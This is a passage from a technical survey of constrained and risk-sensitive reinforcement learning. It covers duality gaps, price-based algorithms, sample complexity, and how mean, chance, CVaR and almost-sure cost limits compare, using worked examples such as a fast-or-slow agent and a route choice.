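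The bound g(λ) is the height at d of the straight line with slope λ that touches the curve v from above. If v is concave, one such line touches it at d, so the lowest bound equals v(d). The slope of that line is the optimal price λ*. In the example, v(d) = 10 + d for limits between 0 and 10, so λ* = 1.

The requirement of room to spare is the *Slater condition*, and it keeps the price finite. If a policy π̂ has expected cost d − ζ, then v(d) = g(λ*) ≥ J_R(π̂) + λ*ζ, which rearranges to

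λ* ≤ (v(d) − J_R(π̂))/ζ.

Always going slow leaves a margin of 4, so the formula gives λ* ≤ (14 − 10)/4 = 1, which here is the exact price. A narrow margin permits a very high price. (With finitely many states and actions, the duality of linear programs closes the gap for any feasible problem, with or without a margin.)

Paternain and colleagues extend the result to policies described by finitely many parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. They assume that for every policy there is a parameter setting whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total, in every state. The optimal dual value then lies below the true optimum by at most

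(B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε/(1−γ),

where B_R and B_C bound the reward and cost of a single step and λ_ε is the optimal price under a slightly tighter limit. With γ = 0.99, bounds of 1, a price of 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. They concede that the assumption often fails in practice, because typical networks output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance.

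They also tested the theory on a grid where the shortest route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved the priced problem exactly at each price, and it grew as they made the policy class coarser. With a very coarse class, the agent could not learn a successful policy. The theorem bounds only the dual value, not the expected cost of the policy an algorithm ends up with.

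### The right price can give the wrong policy

At λ = 1 in the table, both actions have a net reward of 1, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian. Always going fast, for example, has a Lagrangian of 20 − (10 − 4) = 14, which is the optimal value, but its expected cost is 10 against a limit of 4. A standard algorithm given the correct λ could therefore return a policy that exceeds the limit. At λ = 0.99 the only maximiser is always going fast, and at λ = 1.01 it is always going slow. No fixed λ makes going fast 40 per cent of the time the only maximiser.

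*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this happens widely. The optimal policies of the constrained problem always maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal Lagrange multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. If the constrained problem requires randomising, there must be others, because maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic solution.

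Their example is a monitoring task with three places. From the central place the agent must move to one of two outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much as possible at the centre. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task. But if the agent is rewarded for time at the outposts with fixed weights, it either neglects an outpost or stays at one forever, unless both weights equal 1, in which case every policy is optimal.

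The same four researchers wrote the 2019 and 2021 papers. In 2019 they called the constrained problem and the weighted-reward problem equivalent, but in 2021 they said the two are not equivalent. Both statements can be true if the first is about optimal values and the second is about the policies that attain them.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that any policy that is best at the optimal price also solves the constrained problem. It compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the equal mixture guarantees those winnings if the opponent then adjusts. Similarly, the optimal policy in a constrained problem has to remain good when the price changes, which is a stronger condition than being best at one price.

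How much reward a fixed price loses depends on the problem. A fixed price can reliably select only the corners of the curve v, which correspond to deterministic policies. The fast and slow example has two corners, at costs of 0 and 10, so the nearest feasible one loses 4 of the 14 available units of reward. A large problem may have thousands of corners close together, and then a price slightly above the optimum gives a feasible policy that loses very little reward.

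### Can a single reward replace the limit?

The example also bears on the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising one expected sum of rewards can express any goal. The constrained problem ranks three policies, which are always slow, always fast, and a policy that tosses a coin at the start, then goes fast forever with probability 0.4 and slow forever otherwise. The coin toss ranks highest because it earns 14 within the limit, while always slow earns 10 and always fast is infeasible. Under any single reward, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, the coin toss's expected score is 0.4 times that of always fast plus 0.6 times that of always slow. It can't exceed both, so no single reward can reproduce the constrained problem's ranking.

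A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the ranking is strange, because it implies that adding a 40 per cent chance of following an unacceptable plan improves an acceptable one. Someone who would give up one unit of reward to avoid one unit of cost should be indifferent among the three policies, as the price λ = 1 implies. This answer is convincing when the limit is a rough substitute for an exchange rate between cost and reward that nobody has worked out, but less so when the limit is imposed from outside, as in the network contracts.

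### Getting a policy out of the prices

The standard algorithm for finding the price alternates two steps. It finds a best policy π_k at the current price λ_k, then updates the price to

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(J_C(π_k) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises when expected cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it. In the example, an iteration with always fast raises the price by 6η, and one with always slow lowers it by 4η. The price therefore hovers around 1 while the policy keeps switching. For the rises and falls to balance, the algorithm must choose always fast in two iterations out of five. No single iterate is optimal, but their average has exactly the right share of fast steps.

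This suggests averaging the iterates. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², the average is within ε of both the optimal reward and the limit in the model the algorithm is solving. Their algorithm outputs a mixture, so the agent draws one iterate at random and follows it for the whole run. In the fast and slow example, this mixture is the coin-toss policy, under which a run costs either 10 or 0. An algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee on the expected cost can therefore produce a policy whose cost varies widely between runs. With a small table of states, the designer can instead average the occupancy measures and read off a stationary policy. This isn't possible with neural networks, because averaging their weights does not average their policies, and Calvo-Fullana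 and colleagues consider it impractical to store every network from training.

Their solution is to keep updating the price after training. The agent learns a policy that takes both the state and the price as inputs, and during operation it updates the price from the costs it observes, so the price reflects past costs above the limit. In the long-run version of the example, the limit is 0.4 per step, and the agent goes fast while the price is below 1 and slow while it is above. Under assumptions that include a strictly feasible policy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average along each run meets the requirement with probability one, while the reward comes within a distance proportional to η of the optimum. The coin-toss policy lacks this guarantee, since four runs in ten would average a cost of 1 per step. As with any long-run average, though, the costs in a finite stretch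 do not affect it.

The method met the requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps on a task with four regions that the agent had to visit for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. In a comparison on the three-place task, a more common method that changes the policy gradually switched policy about 8,000 rollouts after the price passed its critical value, because the agent had to relearn its response. Such a delay allows larger temporary violations, even if the averages eventually meet the requirements.

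The relative speed of the policy and Lagrange multiplier updates also matters. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, nearly all learning papers that use two speeds update the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly. In the post's simulation with one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between its extremes under this arrangement but converged when the speeds were reversed. The post proposes the reversed order, though its author had not seen a complete proof that it works in general.

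Another remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a term to the objective so that each price has only one best policy. One such term is a reward bonus of 0.1 times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With this bonus, the best policy in the example goes fast exactly 40 per cent of the time at a price of about 1.04. However, the agent is then solving a modified problem, and in larger tasks it will also randomise in states where it would do better not to.

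Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this bias by alternating between solving a regularised decision problem without the limits and projecting onto the set of frequencies that satisfy them. The regularising term keeps each new solution close to a reference point that moves at each iteration, so the original problem stays unchanged. Their method has *last-iterate convergence*, which means that the policy itself converges, without averaging over iterations. It can also detect when no policy satisfies the limits. It requires known transition probabilities and a finite table, so it doesn't by itself solve the problem for an agent that has to learn from experience.

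### How much data a limit requires

The amount of data depends on whether the learned policy may exceed the limit slightly. Vaswani and colleagues study an agent with a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the agent must return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum and whose expected cost is at most d + ε. Under *strict feasibility*, the expected cost must be at most d. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let ζ be the *Slater constant*, the largest margin below the limit that any policy achieves. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, treat the harder case without a simulator, where the agent plays episodes of H steps and can sample only the states it reaches. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two papers give these requirements:

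| Setting | Excess of ε allowed | No excess allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted (queries) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| No simulator (episodes of H steps) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

Under relaxed feasibility, both requirements match the best possible figure for problems with no cost limit. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound for strict feasibility that matches their algorithm, so the problem itself requires the extra data. Their figure for strict feasibility is 1/((1−γ)²ζ²) times their figure for relaxed feasibility. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 100/ζ², which is about 6 for the margin of 4 in the fast and slow example and 625 for a margin of 0.4.

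The extra factors come from the price λ*. To ensure it meets the true limit despite estimation errors, an algorithm aims for a slightly tighter one. Each unit of tightening loses up to λ* units of reward, and with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, λ* can be as high as 1/((1−γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε in reward, the algorithm can tighten the limit by only about ε(1−γ)ζ, so it has to estimate the expected cost to that accuracy. Replacing ε with ε(1−γ)ζ in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

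*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows the same dependence on the margin for long-run averages. When the limit must be met strictly, the number of samples needed also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²). Learning therefore takes many samples when a limit leaves little room, as safety limits often do. Vaswani and colleagues show that the agent can estimate an unknown margin to within a factor of 2, but the number of additional queries again grows as 1/ζ².

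### Violations while the agent learns

A strictly feasible final policy says nothing about the costs the agent incurred while learning it. Theorists usually measure those by adding up the excess expected cost over K episodes:

max(0, Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d)).

In this sum, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Suppose the agent uses always fast in two of every five episodes and always slow in the other three. The excess is 2 × 6 = 12 and the unused allowance is 3 × 4 = 12, so the measured violation is zero however many times this repeats. The switching algorithm behaves this way. A stricter measure, Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), counts only the excess and grows by 12 every five episodes. Liu, Li and Yang describe this stricter measure in their review of earlier work, but their own bound uses the sum that allows cancellation.

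*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can avoid violations throughout learning if it starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. The agent repeats that policy until its estimates of the environment are good enough. It then considers only policies whose expected cost meets the limit under a pessimistic estimate, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With high probability, every policy it uses is feasible. Its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the optimal policy, grows roughly as √K. The regret bound also grows as the safe policy's margin below the cost limit shrinks.

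If the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not what it is, it may have to exceed the limit while exploring. The same paper gives an algorithm for this case that uses prices and a gradually shrinking safety margin. It keeps the total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on K, but unused allowance again offsets excess in that total.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) removes the cancellation by counting only the excess. Its algorithm keeps the total violation constant up to logarithmic factors once the number of episodes T is large enough. In exchange, its regret, which also ignores episodes with more reward than the optimum, grows as T^(5/6). Over a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000 and √T is 1,000, so the guarantee on reward is much weaker than in the 2021 work.

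Rewards need the stricter measure too, because an agent that breaks the limit can earn more than the best feasible policy. By duality, no policy has a Lagrangian above v(d) at the optimal multiplier λ*, so the extra reward is bounded by J_R(π) − v(d) ≤ λ*(J_C(π) − d). For example, with λ* = 1, the always-fast policy exceeds the limit by 6 and earns 6 more than the best feasible policy. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this inequality to bound regret and violation without cancellation in *contextual bandits*, one-step problems in which an action doesn't affect later states. Its regret bound depends on the Slater margin, but its violation bound doesn't.

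Even the strictest of these guarantees concerns expected cost, so "zero violation" doesn't rule out single episodes that cost far more than the limit.

### Where duality breaks

The proof that the duality gap is zero assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. Designers often know these only roughly and want a policy that performs well for every plausible set. In this *robust* problem, a policy is judged by its lowest expected reward over the plausible transitions, and each constraint must hold under the transitions that are worst for it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state counterexample in which the duality gap is positive.

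Their example can represent a robot that earns 1 for each step at work and must also spend some minimum discounted time at an inspection station. At work, it can request inspection, and the request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step at the station, it returns to work. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the robot requests inspection with probability q at each work step. Its expected discounted reward is then guaranteed to be at least 4/(2 + 0.75q), with the worst case at a success probability of 0.75. Its expected discounted inspection time is at least 2q/(8 + q), with the worst case at 0.25.

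The paper's numerical example requires an inspection time of 1, which no policy can guarantee because the formula reaches at most 2/9. The example works with a requirement of 1/9. The best stationary policy then has q = 8/17 and a guaranteed reward of 1.70, while the dual value is about 1.727, a gap of 0.027, or 1.6 per cent of the reward.

The gap arises from the restriction to stationary policies. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether it will always or never request inspection. It is guaranteed an average inspection time of 1/9 and an average reward of 1.727. If the transitions were known, some stationary policy would match both averages, but here no stationary policy matches them for every success probability at once. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by another group that duality holds for a different class of policies.

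They also point out that methods that use prices may still converge when the gap is positive. Their own algorithm doesn't use prices. It reduces the violation when the policy violates a constraint and improves the reward otherwise. It converges to within an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty. In a grid where the agent trained on firm ground but might slip in the test, the algorithm learned a longer and safer path, while a comparison method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one. The comparison method doesn't use prices either, so the experiment supports planning for the worst case but doesn't measure how much harm a duality gap causes.

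## How an average limit differs from risk-sensitive limits

Suppose two policies earn the same expected reward. Policy A has a total cost of 25 in every episode. Policy B has no cost in 95 per cent of episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 5 per cent, which averages 0.05 × 500 = 25. A risk-neutral limit of d = 25 treats them alike. That may be fine if the cost is wear on a gearbox, but if a cost of 500 is a crash, the designer probably wants a limit that separates the two. Several *risk-sensitive* limits can do this because they depend on how the cost varies between episodes as well as on its mean. They can rule out B for different reasons, and one of them can accept B and reject A.

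### Variance, chance, tail and worst case

Write Z for the total cost of a single episode, so that J_C(π) is the mean of Z. The two policies compare as follows.

| Measure of the cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | about 109 |
| Chance of exceeding 25 | 0 | 5 per cent |
| CVaR at level 0.90 | 25 | 250 |
| CVaR at level 0.95 | 25 | 500 |
| Highest possible cost | 25 | 500 |

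A *variance constraint* requires Var(Z) ≤ v. Policy A has a variance of 0, and B has 0.05 × 500² − 25² = 11,875, so any v below 11,875 admits A and excludes B. But unusually low costs raise the variance just as unusually high ones do. Suppose an engineer improves A so that one episode in twenty has zero cost and the rest still have a cost of 25. No episode has a higher cost than before, yet the variance rises from 0 to about 30, so a limit of v = 20 would exclude the improved policy. A variance constraint also admits a policy with a cost of 1,000 in every episode, so it needs to be combined with a limit on the mean.

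A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold z:

P(Z > z) ≤ β.

With z = 25 and β = 0.01, only A passes. With β = 0.05 both pass, and B would still pass if its crashes cost five million instead of 500, because the constraint doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds z. With z = 20 and β = 0.05, B passes and A fails, since A exceeds 20 in every episode. Whether the inequality is strict can also matter. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) limits the probability that the cost reaches or exceeds the threshold, so its version rejects A at a threshold of 25.

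A chance constraint can also be written with the *value at risk*, VaR_α(Z), the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least α. Requiring VaR_α(Z) ≤ z is the same as requiring P(Z > z) ≤ 1−α. For B the value at risk is 0 at the 0.90 and 0.95 levels, so it is unaffected by a crash in one episode in twenty. Chow and colleagues also object that value at risk isn't a *coherent* risk measure. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two costs combined be no more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two robots follow policy B independently. Each has a value at risk of 0 at level 0.95, but both avoid a crash in only 0.95² = 90.25 per cent of episodes, so the value at risk of their combined cost is 500.

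The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the mean cost in the worst (1−α) share of episodes, and a CVaR constraint requires it to be at most b. Under policy B, the worst 5 per cent of episodes are all crashes, so the CVaR at level 0.95 is 500. The worst 10 per cent are half crashes and half episodes with no cost, so the CVaR at level 0.90 is 250. With b = 100, a constraint at either level admits A and excludes B. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at level 0 and never falls as the level rises, so a CVaR limit is never looser than a mean limit with the same number. A CVaR limit also bounds the value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev note in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that a portfolio with a low CVaR necessarily has a low value at risk too. For the two robots together, the CVaR at level 0.95 is 525, well under the 1,000 obtained by adding their separate CVaRs. This is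 consistent with CVaR being coherent, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) report in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

Papers differ in how they notate and describe CVaR. Some use α for the share of bad episodes, so their level 0.05 is level 0.95 here. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes CVaR in words as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the value at risk. That works for continuous costs but not for B at level 0.90, where the value at risk is 0. Every episode costs at least 0, so the description gives the ordinary expected cost, 25. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, describe CVaR more exactly as a weighted average of the value at risk and the losses beyond it. For B this is half of 0 plus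 half of 500, or 250.

An *almost-sure constraint* requires P(Z ≤ d) = 1. It admits A at d = 25 and B only at d = 500 or more. It is the natural choice for a hard resource limit, such as the charge in a battery. Haviv proposed a constraint of this kind, which applies the limit to every run. It treats a policy that crashes in one episode in a billion the same as one that crashes in every episode.

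### A formula for the mean of the worst episodes

A CVaR limit looks awkward to work with, because which episodes count as the worst depends on the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed the difficulty with the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺]/(1−α) },

where (Z − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds ν, or 0 if it doesn't.

To see why it holds, take any number ν. In every episode, Z is at most ν + (Z − ν)⁺. The CVaR is the average of Z over the worst (1−α) share of episodes, so it is at most ν plus the average of (Z − ν)⁺ over those episodes. That average is at most E[(Z − ν)⁺]/(1−α), because those episodes have probability 1−α and (Z − ν)⁺ is never negative in the others. Every ν therefore gives an upper bound on the CVaR. The bound is exact when ν is the value at risk, because Z is then at least ν throughout the worst share, where it equals ν + (Z − ν)⁺, and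 at most ν in every other episode, where (Z − ν)⁺ is zero.

For policy B at level 0.90 and any ν between 0 and 500, the expression is ν + 0.05(500 − ν)/0.1 = 250 + ν/2. Its minimum is 250, at ν = 0. At level 0.95, the expression equals 500 for every ν in that range.

The formula replaces the tail calculation with an ordinary expectation and one extra unknown, ν, which makes it suitable for learning from samples. Chow and colleagues adjust ν along with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ. Their algorithm raises ν when the fraction of sampled episodes with a cost of at least ν is above 1−α, and lowers it when the fraction is below 1−α. They prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, which is a weaker result than the zero duality gap for limits on expected cost.

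### Why the agent has to know what it has spent

Under a mean limit, a unit of cost counts the same however much cost the episode has already accumulated, which is why stationary policies suffice. Under tail and almost-sure limits, the accumulated cost matters, because a further cost of 25 can take one episode over the threshold but not another, even if the robot is in the same state in both.

For example, a van crosses a town, at a cost of 0 or 25 with equal probability, and then drives home on a road where it can go fast, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 25, or slow, for a reward of 1 and no cost. The limit on total cost is 25. If the limit applies to the mean, the van can go fast half of the time, regardless of the cost in town. It earns 1.5 on average, and its total cost is 50 in a quarter of the runs. If the limit must hold almost surely, the van can go fast only when the cost in town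 was 0. It still earns 1.5 on average, and every run has a total cost of 25. A van that doesn't track the cost so far must always go slow under the almost-sure limit, and earns only 1.

Under a worst-case limit, a policy that ignores history is generally not optimal and may not be feasible. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with electric cars that must not run out of charge before the next station, where a driver can't choose well without considering the charge already used. The same problem arises under a limit on variance. In an example from *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011), an agent that accepts a gamble receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If the total must have zero variance,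 an agent that remembers the outcome takes the gamble, then chooses the opposite number and always ends with 1. An agent without that memory has to refuse the gamble and ends with 0.

The remedy is to make past spending part of the state. Wachi and colleagues use a remaining budget η that starts at η₀ = d and changes by the rule

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t)/γ,

where c_t is the cost at step t. Dividing by γ restates the budget from the viewpoint of the new step, the same correction that a replanning agent needs. If costs are never negative, the discounted total stays within d exactly when c_t ≤ η_t at every step. A limit on a whole episode thus becomes a rule for each action.

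When the state includes the remaining budget, the fast and slow schedule that incurred a total cost of exactly 4 in every run no longer depends on the time step. It becomes a stationary policy that goes fast whenever the remaining budget is at least 1.

A CVaR limit needs a similar variable. In the version by Chow and colleagues, the budget starts at ν instead of d, and at the end of the episode the agent is penalized λ/(1−α) for each unit of cost beyond this budget. With ν and λ fixed, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process on the larger state space. *Saute RL* (2022) starts the budget at d because it imposes an almost-sure limit, and notes that this lets the agent learn one policy that works for a range of budgets.

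The two works disagree about how much theory supports the CVaR version. Chow and colleagues credit Ott and Bäuerle with showing that a CVaR-constrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the time, the state and the cost so far. *Saute RL* interprets that result as covering only unconstrained problems. A one-step example supports this narrower reading. One action earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 10, the other earns 1 at no cost, and the CVaR at level 0.5 is limited to 5. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit earns 1. Taking the costly action a quarter of the time makes the cost in the worst half of episodes average exactly 5, and earns 1.25 on average. As with mean limits, an optimal policy may have to randomise, even when it can depend on the cost so far.

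### What a limit on the mean does guarantee

A mean limit isn't silent about bad episodes. If costs are never negative, every episode that costs at least z contributes at least z to the total behind the average. This gives *Markov's inequality*:

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ J_C(π)/z.

With d = 25, the cost can reach 100 in at most 25 per cent of episodes and 500 in at most 5 per cent. Policy B reaches 500 in exactly 5 per cent of episodes, so no better general bound exists. The same reasoning limits the CVaR at level α to d/(1−α), which is 250 at level 0.90, and B reaches this limit too. If no episode's cost can exceed 500, the mean limit also bounds the variance, and B has the largest variance possible for a policy with a mean cost of 25.

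A designer can use these bounds to set a mean limit low enough to enforce the tail limit they want, but the mean limit may have to be very strict. For the bounds to guarantee that at most 1 per cent of episodes cost 100 or more, d has to be 1. That excludes policy A, even though its cost never comes near 100. The bounds also fail if costs can be negative. For example, a policy that costs 500 in half of its episodes and −450 in the other half also has a mean of 25.

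For visits to unsafe states, the corresponding tool is the *union bound*, which is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is therefore at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability of being in one, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted limit of 0.05 on the expected number of unsafe steps guarantees that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain any. If each unsafe episode contains ten unsafe steps, only 0.5 per cent of episodes can be unsafe under this limit, which may be ten times stricter than the designer intended. Discounting weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.9, a visit at step 20 counts for only 0.12, so a discounted limit of 0.05 guarantees only that the chance of a visit by step 20 is at most 41 per cent.

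The bound becomes an equality when an episode can contain only one failure. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, arrange this by splitting failure into two states. A robot that falls first enters a state with a cost of 1, and from there it moves to a state with no cost and no exit. A failure at step T therefore costs γ^T in total. If we treat discounting as a chance 1−γ of stopping after each step, γ^T is also the probability that the episode is still running at step T. The expected discounted cost is then the probability that the agent fails before the episode stops, and a mean limit of δ is a chance constraint with a tolerated failure probability of δ. (A robot experiment among the field records derives a chance limit from a cumulative one in a related way.)

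This probability is discounted, so late failures add little to the expected cost. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to fall over at step 300 has an expected cost of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and would satisfy a failure limit of 5 per cent.

Risk-neutrality does no harm when an episode's total cost can only be 0 or one fixed amount, because the mean then determines how often failures happen. The problem with A and B arises because one cost signal combines small, certain costs with large, rare ones. A designer can remove much of this problem within the risk-neutral framework by giving crashes and wear separate cost signals, each with its own limit.

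### How seven formulations relate

Wachi and colleagues work out which common safety constraints are versions of one another. In the table, c_t is the cost at step t, and each d, with or without a subscript, is a limit the designer chooses.

| Formulation | Requirement | Proved relation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d | can be rewritten as expected cost at each step |
| Expected unsafe visits | expected discounted number of unsafe steps ≤ d | is an expected total cost with indicator costs |
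| Joint chance constraint | P(any step is unsafe) ≤ d | follows from a limit on undiscounted unsafe visits |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t | covers both expected totals above |
| Almost-sure total cost | P(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ d) = 1 | can be rewritten as almost-sure cost with changing limits |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | P(c_t ≤ d) = 1 for every t | is a special case of changing limits |
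| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limits | P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t | covers both almost-sure forms above |

The constraints thus form two families, one based on expectations and the other on certainty, and each has one member that generalizes the others. The joint chance constraint fits less neatly because a limit on unsafe visits is only a *conservative approximation* of it. Every policy that satisfies the limit also satisfies the chance constraint, but the converse does not hold. This follows from the union bound. Wachi and colleagues discuss variance limits separately, and CVaR limits are not among the seven.

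A cumulative limit can be rewritten as equivalent limits at each step, which allow the same policies. But a designer can't fix these step limits in advance, because they depend on the remaining budget. For an expected total, the limit at step t is the expected budget that the policy itself has left by then, so it differs between policies. Suppose each of two steps may cost 0 or 1, and the total is limited to 1. One policy may incur a cost of 1 on the first step, and another may do so on the second. Any fixed step limits that allow both policies also allow one that incurs a cost of 1 on each step, which exceeds the total limit. In the almost-sure case, the step limit is the actual budget left in the current run, so the agent must track that budget to apply it.

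The choice within a family is therefore largely a matter of convenience, and Wachi and colleagues consider limits on single steps easier to handle. The families themselves impose different requirements. With non-negative costs, an almost-sure limit of 25 implies a mean limit of 25, but B shows that the reverse is false.

### What risk sensitivity costs in computation

The linear program can handle the risk-sensitive limits if the state includes the cost so far. For a chance constraint, the agent incurs a final cost of 1 if the episode's total exceeds z and 0 otherwise, and the expected final cost is limited to β. For a CVaR constraint with a given ν, the final cost is (Z − ν)⁺ and its mean is limited to (1−α)(b − ν), followed by a search over ν. Both are risk-neutral constrained problems on a larger state space, which needs a copy of every state for every total that an episode can have reached.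 With 1,000 states and whole-number totals from 0 to 500, the table has 501,000 entries before counting actions or time steps.

This growth is unavoidable in general. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that earning a required mean reward under a limit on the variance of the reward is NP-hard in problems of finite length. Their proof builds a decision process from a list of whole numbers. With probability one half, the process ends at once with a reward of 0. Otherwise it passes through one state for each number, where the agent either adds that number to its total or subtracts it. The variance can be zero only if the total along this second branch is also 0, which requires splitting the list into two groups with equal sums. This is possible for 3, 5 and 8, because 3 + 5 = 8, but nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether a long list of large numbers can be split this way.

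The hardness in this proof comes from large numbers. If rewards are whole numbers of modest size, an algorithm can track the accumulated reward explicitly and run in time polynomial in their magnitude (*pseudopolynomial* time). For policies that ignore the accumulated reward, the problem stays NP-hard even when every reward is 0, 1 or −1. Restricting the agent to these simpler policies therefore makes its problem harder and lowers what it can achieve.

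Variance is also harder to handle because it isn't linear in the frequencies of the enlarged problem. The means of Z and Z² are linear in them, but the variance is the mean of Z² minus the square of the mean of Z. An agent that always earns 0 has no variance, and neither does one that always earns 1,000, but tossing a fair coin between them gives a variance of 250,000. The attainable pairs of mean and variance therefore need not form a convex set, so the argument that there is no duality gap for mean limits doesn't carry over. Mannor and Tsitsiklis solve the problem approximately by dividing the possible means into narrow intervals and minimising the mean of Z² within each one. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still introduced the problem as one for which no efficient approach existed.

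The same is true of chance constraints. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) shows that finding the policy with the highest probability of reaching a target is NP-hard, as is the variant in which that probability is a constraint. Pseudopolynomial algorithms solve both. For CVaR, the experience in finance is more encouraging. Rockafellar and Uryasev report that linear programming makes large CVaR calculations practical, and Krokhmal and colleagues impose several CVaR limits at different levels to shape the whole distribution of losses. But a robot must choose an action at every step in light of earlier losses, which the S&P 100 portfolio problem in Krokhmal and colleagues' case study does not require.

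These hardness results all concern exact solutions in the worst case, but a learning agent with a neural network only approximates a solution, even when the limit is on the mean. In practice, a risk-sensitive limit still requires the agent to have an extra input and enough bad episodes in its data to estimate the tail. At level 0.95, only one episode in twenty provides information about the limited quantity.

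### What it costs in reward

A stricter limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, so it can only lower the best attainable reward. An example by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, the published version of their preprint, lets us measure the loss. An agent chooses among three routes. One has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and each of the others has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5. The number 4 serves as the limit on cost. Working out the best policy under each kind of limit gives:

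| Limit | Runs on a costly route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 4 | 50 per cent | 5.5 |
| Cost above 4 in at most 20 per cent of runs | 20 per cent | 4 |
| CVaR at level 0.90 at most 4 | 5 per cent | 3.25 |
| Cost at most 4 in every run | none | 3 |

Jiang and colleagues compare the last row with the policy in the second, which they get by keeping the probability of every route at 0.1 or more, and they judge the hard limit too conservative. (They give the expected cost of the second policy as 3.8, but it is 3.4 when calculated from their own figures.) Whether they are right depends on what the cost represents. If 4 is a delivery budget, avoiding an overspend of 1 isn't worth giving up almost half of the reward. But half of the runs in the first row end with a stranded car if 4 is the charge in the battery.

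Learning can add to the loss of reward, because an agent that avoids risk also avoids the exploration it needs to find a safe way to earn more. In a maze with a short risky path and a long safe one, McCarthy and colleagues found that an agent with a CVaR limit learned to take neither path.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that, under a variance limit, a decision maker who has been unexpectedly lucky early on may deliberately seek losses later, because an unusually good total would increase the variance. For example, a robot that incurred unusually little cost in the morning could bump into things in the afternoon to bring its total back towards the average. CVaR limits give no such incentive, since extra cost can never lower the mean cost of the worst episodes.

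### Risk in the cost, in the reward and in the model

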